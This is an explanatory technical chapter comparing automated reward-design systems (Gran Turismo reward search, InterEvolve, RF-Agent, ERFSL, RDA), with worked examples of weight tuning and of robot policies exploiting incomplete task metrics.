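### A racing reward from one sentence

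*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* adapts the loop to a task with no agreed metric. The instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The comparison was GT Sophy, Sony AI's racing agent, whose reward took experts a long time to refine. Each run of the system had four rounds:

1. GPT-4o writes ten rewards, each a weighted sum of components, and chooses the weights itself.
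2. A filter keeps the five rewards that agree best with earlier judgements of driving.
3. The program trains an agent on each of the five for a fifth of the usual training time.
4. A vision-language model compares every pair of agents, using video and driving data, and a statistical model turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person describes how the winner drives, and GPT-4o revises its reward.

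GPT-4o labels each revision as a new weight, a rewritten component, a deleted component or an added one. These labels show which revisions changed the form, but the system never searches for the best weights within a form.

The researchers tested the final agents in four-lap races, starting last behind 19 other cars. They counted an agent as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran the full system and two simpler versions ten times each:

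| | Full system | One reward per round | No human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the sportsmanship limits | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Runs that placed better than GT Sophy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best agent's average distance from first place | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from first place, and a human expert averaged 549. The best of ten runs reached 243 metres, but seven didn't beat GT Sophy. The vision-language model was a reasonable judge. Its choices matched people's 74% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79% of the time.

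The search required a lot of computation. Fully training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one data-centre GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, each shortened training run takes about two days, and the system does 20 of them per search, which takes about 40 days in total.

### The trajectory alignment coefficient

The filter in step 2 uses the trajectory alignment coefficient, the score that helped practitioners choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty. It measures how often a reward agrees with a judge about which of two clips is better:

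σ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

The coefficient is 1 if the reward agrees with every judgement, −1 if it disagrees with every one, and around 0 if it does no better than chance.

For example, a reward might be progress minus w times contact with other cars, and a judge might rank four clips in the order A, B, C, D.

| Clip | Progress per step | Contact per step | Reward, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 2 |
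|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast and clean | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B: faster, brushes a car | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 5 |
| C: slow and clean | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D: fastest, rams other cars | 9 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

Four clips make six pairs. With w = 0.5, the reward ranks only two pairs in the same order as the judge (A over C and B over C), so the coefficient is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. With w = 2, it ranks all six in the same order, so the coefficient is 1.

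A filter that scored this reward at w = 0.5 would probably discard it, although its form is fine and any w between 1.25 and 3 gives a perfect score. The weight-feasibility test avoids this mistake by checking whether any weights satisfy all the judgements. A filter meant to compare forms should therefore score each one at its best weights. This takes little extra work, because the clips already exist and no agent has to train.

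The version used for Gran Turismo compares average rewards per step, because the clips vary in length and a long race resembles a task that never ends. Averages can mislead in tasks that an agent can cut short. When the delivery robot lost 5 points per step, delivery averaged −2.5 per step and the stairwell −5, so the reward would have passed under this version. But the robot took the stairs because the total return was −5 for the stairwell and −10 for delivery.

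The filter probably did little for the racing agents. The researchers found that the coefficient needed about 100 judgements to predict the vision-language model's preferences between agents comfortably better than chance. Each round added ten judgements, so even the last round's filter had only 30. The advantage over the version with one reward per round more likely came from training five agents and choosing the best.

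### What a near-perfect correlation misses

The researchers retuned the weights of two unsuccessful rewards. Both then correlated almost perfectly with a successful reward, but only one succeeded.

The researchers recorded laps by one agent at every tenth stage of its training, so the data covered both clumsy and competent driving. They adjusted each reward's weights to maximise its correlation with the successful reward on those laps, then rescaled the whole reward to match the successful reward's scale. Scale matters because the learning algorithm adds a fixed bonus for varied choices. They then trained three new agents on each retuned reward. In the unsuccessful case, the agents finished in better positions than before but spent more time in collisions.

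The correlations were so high partly because the generated rewards had similar terms. All 200 rewards that the system trained on included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% included one for smooth driving.

A correlation over recorded steps also gives little weight to rare events. Suppose a good reward is progress minus 5 for each step in contact with another car. Progress has a standard deviation of 1, and contact happens on one step in 1,000, independently of progress. A reward that counts only progress has a correlation of 0.99 with the good one, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid contact. The two rewards diverge once training makes contact more common.

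This would be consistent with the extra collisions, but the study does not establish that it was the problem. Pan and colleagues found the same weakness in their traffic and pandemic rewards, where strong correlations did not prevent harm. A low correlation after retuning suggests that a form differs from the reference reward, but a high one only justifies training an agent to check. The reference itself may also be a poor guide, since similarity to GT Sophy's reward was barely correlated with how well an agent placed (−0.18).

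### An outer loop for form and an inner loop for constants

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) completely separates the search over a reward's form from the search over its weights. A simulated humanoid robot has to push, carry, tip or kick a box in ways its controller was never trained on. A language model writes a reward with up to three stages, each with its own terms and a condition for moving on. For example, one reward for putting a box on a table has a carrying stage, a release stage and seven constants.

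The model revises the stages and terms in the outer loop. CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, tunes each proposal's constants in the inner loop before the program compares the proposal with the best reward function so far. CMA-ES samples several settings at random, shifts its sampling towards those that worked best, and repeats.

This is practical because no agent has to learn from scratch. The controller already has many behaviours, and a list of numbers selects among them. To get the list for a new reward, the program scores about 50,000 stored states and averages their learned encodings, giving high-scoring states more weight. Testing a reward therefore takes a batch of simulated attempts instead of a training run.

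Each proposal gets the same tuning budget of 192 attempts. CMA-ES tries four settings in each of three generations and runs each setting from 16 starting positions. The program then tests the best proposal and the current leader on 64 other starting positions, three times each. The proposal replaces the leader only if its improvement is larger than the variation between repeated tests.

Xu and colleagues measured success on eight kinds of task, with and without each loop:

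| | Constants as written | Constants tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's first reward | 32.2% | 34.6% |
| Reward after revising the form | 51.6% | 86.5% |

Tuning the first reward added only 2.4 percentage points, but a search that revised the reward's form ended 34.9 points higher when it also tuned its proposals. Revising the form added 19.4 points without tuning and 51.9 with it. A designer who tried either change alone would therefore have underestimated its benefit, especially that of tuning, which would have seemed hardly to matter.

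The two results in the bottom row come from separate searches, so their final rewards differ in form as well as constants. The search without tuning also used the rollouts that tuning would have used to try more forms. The 34.9 points therefore measure the value of tuning within the search, including its effect on which forms are kept.

Tuning raised the success rate of a person's reward from 8% to 18%. Results varied by task. Policies trained on the model's first reward, once tuned, pushed a box to a mark every time, so that task needed no new form. For carrying a box at chest height, both the person's reward and the model's first attempt stayed at 0% after tuning, while the revised form reached 100%. The optimiser tried only 12 settings, so the zeros don't prove that no constants would work. A limited search can miss a small good region, as with Roy and colleagues' grid of penalties.

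Most of the improvement came with the first revision, which raised success from 32% to 75%. Success stayed near 75% for the next two revisions and reached 86.5% after the fourth. Two other ablations show which changes of form helped. Limiting every reward to a single stage reduced success to 44.7%, the largest drop of any ablation. Asking the model to write new rewards from scratch instead of repairing the leading reward reduced it to 68.9%.

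A complete search took 2.1 GPU-hours per kind of task, compared with 0.6 for tuning one fixed reward. It also used about 230,000 language model tokens, but simulation took most of the time.

### Separate moves without separate tuning

*RF-Agent* gives a language model separate instructions for changing a reward's form and its weights, but does not tune each form before scoring it. It stores rewards in a tree, placing each new version below the one it came from. A search rule balances returning to high-scoring branches with trying less explored ones. Each expansion of the tree produces eight rewards: two with a changed structure, two with changed weights, and four that draw on rewards elsewhere in the tree.

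The model also receives advice on reading the training log. If a component's value hardly changes during training, the agent cannot optimise it as written, so it may need rewriting. If a component is much larger or smaller than the others, its scale may be the problem. The first rule can mislead when the learner has failed, because a bonus for reaching the goal also stays at 0 if the agent never gets there.

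In one published example, two robot hands pass an object to each other. The weight-changing move doubles the success bonus and halves a penalty for uneven hand positions. The structure-changing move turns a penalty for keeping the hands apart into a bonus for keeping them close, but it also halves the distance that counts as success and changes several other constants. If the new reward scored worse, the score alone would not show whether the bonus was a bad idea.

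The ablations do not test structure changes and weight changes separately either, so they do not show how much each contributed. A simulated four-legged "ant" reached a speed score of 5.13 with only these two kinds of change, 4.85 with neither, and 6.22 with every kind of change.

Using GPT-4o, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 across seven robot tasks, compared with Eureka's 2.00, on a scale where a human-designed reward scores 1. Much of the gap comes from one task, opening a cabinet. Policies trained on the human-designed reward succeeded only 11% of the time, so RF-Agent's 79% counts as 10.7. Without the cabinet task, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19.

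Both systems tested 80 rewards per task in this comparison. RF-Agent took about nine hours to do this on a server with four consumer GPUs, and about 40 hours for harder two-handed tasks with 512 rewards each. The language model cost only 32 cents for the ant task, so training was the main expense here too.

### A weight 500 times too large

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finishes the reward components before starting on their weights. A language model writes one component for each of the user's requirements, and a second prompt checks each component's code separately. The model then proposes five sets of weights and uses a summary of the training results to choose which weights to raise, lower or adjust slightly.

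In a simulated task that balanced service against energy use, the researchers made the energy weight 500 times too large. Over five trials, the system took an average of 5.2 rounds to find weights that met the requirements. It took 6.4 rounds without the summary of the training logs and 8.6 with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

At five sets of weights per round, 5.2 rounds is about 26 training runs. A designer who already knew which weight was wrong could correct an error of this size by halving that weight nine times. The language model had to work out which weight to change, and it did this poorly when prompted to write complete new reward functions. It took small, random steps and tended to raise other weights instead of lowering the energy penalty.

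The experiment shows that a very bad weight can be easy to repair when the components are right. It covers only one task and one deliberately bad weight, so it doesn't show how the method would perform if a component were missing, a problem that more rounds of weight changes would not fix.

### Packages delivered by kicking and throwing

All these systems need a way to choose among candidate rewards, and a task metric can leave out something the designer cares about. Lee and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid the task of walking to a package, standing behind it and pushing it to a target while keeping contact. Rewards from a person and from Eureka produced robots that kicked or threw the package. The benchmark's success measure checked only where the package ended up, so a throw that reached the target counted as a success.

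The Reward Design Agent (RDA) splits the instruction into subtasks. It uses a vision-language model to score each subtask from videos of each trained agent and explain what went wrong. In one run, the robot leaned its torso against the box and pushed it to the target. It succeeded every time, but its behaviour scored 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction.

RDA responded by changing how the reward combined its terms. It multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing earned little unless both hands were on the box. After further revisions, the instruction-following score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

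Lee and colleagues did not test whether a larger weight on hand contact would have worked, and it might have. Suppose leaning earns 1 for movement and 0.2 for contact on each step, while pushing with both hands earns 0.7 and 1. If the reward is movement plus w times contact, pushing with both hands earns more when 0.7 + w > 1 + 0.2w, or w > 0.375. Multiplying the two terms avoids the need to find that threshold, but it gives the robot almost no reward for moving the box before it learns to use its hands.

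Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions and Eureka 0.47, with Eureka slightly ahead on success. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the gap was smaller (0.95 and 0.87). An ablation on two tasks shows how much the videos mattered:

| System | Follows the instruction | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Starting each round from the best trained agent | 0.35 | 0.55 |
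| Adding video analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Adding subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The video analysis helped the model revise the reward and also determined the winner of each round, so the table doesn't separate the effect of better revisions from that of better selection. GPT-5 judged the videos during the search and GPT-4.1 judged the final agents. Both models come from the same company, so they may overlook the same faults. Human ratings would be a stronger test.

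RDA had trouble when an early subtask conflicted with a later one. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it. The RDA paper suggests giving the policy the current subtask as an input. InterEvolve's stages could help in a similar way, because the reward for holding a box can stop when the release stage begins.

### Giving every form the same chance

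These experiments support a procedure that a designer can also follow by hand:

1. **Choose the task metric first.** Keep it fixed while the rewards change, and include any limits on how the agent may do the task. Check that doing nothing fails. In InterEvolve's tasks, a robot that stood still met 49% of the individual criteria but never completed a task, so full success was the better measure.
2. **Screen forms on existing behaviour.** Score each form at its best weights. With only a few dozen judgements, use the scores to spot obvious faults, not to choose a winner.
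3. **Tune each form within a fixed budget.** Give each the same number of trials, because extra trials give a form more chances to get a lucky score.
4. **Compare the tuned versions under the same conditions.** Retest the winner on new starting conditions, and accept it only if the gain exceeds the normal variation between runs.
5. **Revise the part that failed.** If the best tuned version still falls short, look at what the agent does and change the relevant term or stage, keeping the rest.

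A fixed budget makes the comparison fairer, but a rejected form may still have had good weights that the search missed. For a weighted sum, the weight-feasibility test can sometimes prove that no good weights exist. It's also worth running the return-comparison test before rejecting a form, because a reward can't be judged from the behavior of an agent that failed to learn.

The right number of trials depends on how long each one takes. If each of InterEvolve's 12 settings needed a two-day training run in Gran Turismo, tuning one form would take 24 days and tuning 20 forms would take 480. A designer might tune only the two or three most promising forms, or start with shorter training runs. Short runs favour rewards that produce fast early learning, so the rewards that do best in them still need full training.

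All five systems searched in simulators, where an agent can fail thousands of times without damage and a program can read quantities such as contact and distance exactly. After the search finished, InterEvolve's rewards for pushing and kicking a box also worked on a physical robot. The other four studies report no physical tests.

The rewards that win a search may also work well only under the conditions of that search. Most of these experiments used between three and ten runs per setting. Each study also trained its agents with a single learning algorithm, so its rewards could be overfitted to that algorithm. When Xu and colleagues used their finished rewards on three other boxes, average success fell from 86.5% to between 36% and 59%. Adapting the rewards to each box by hand raised it to between 79% and 89%.
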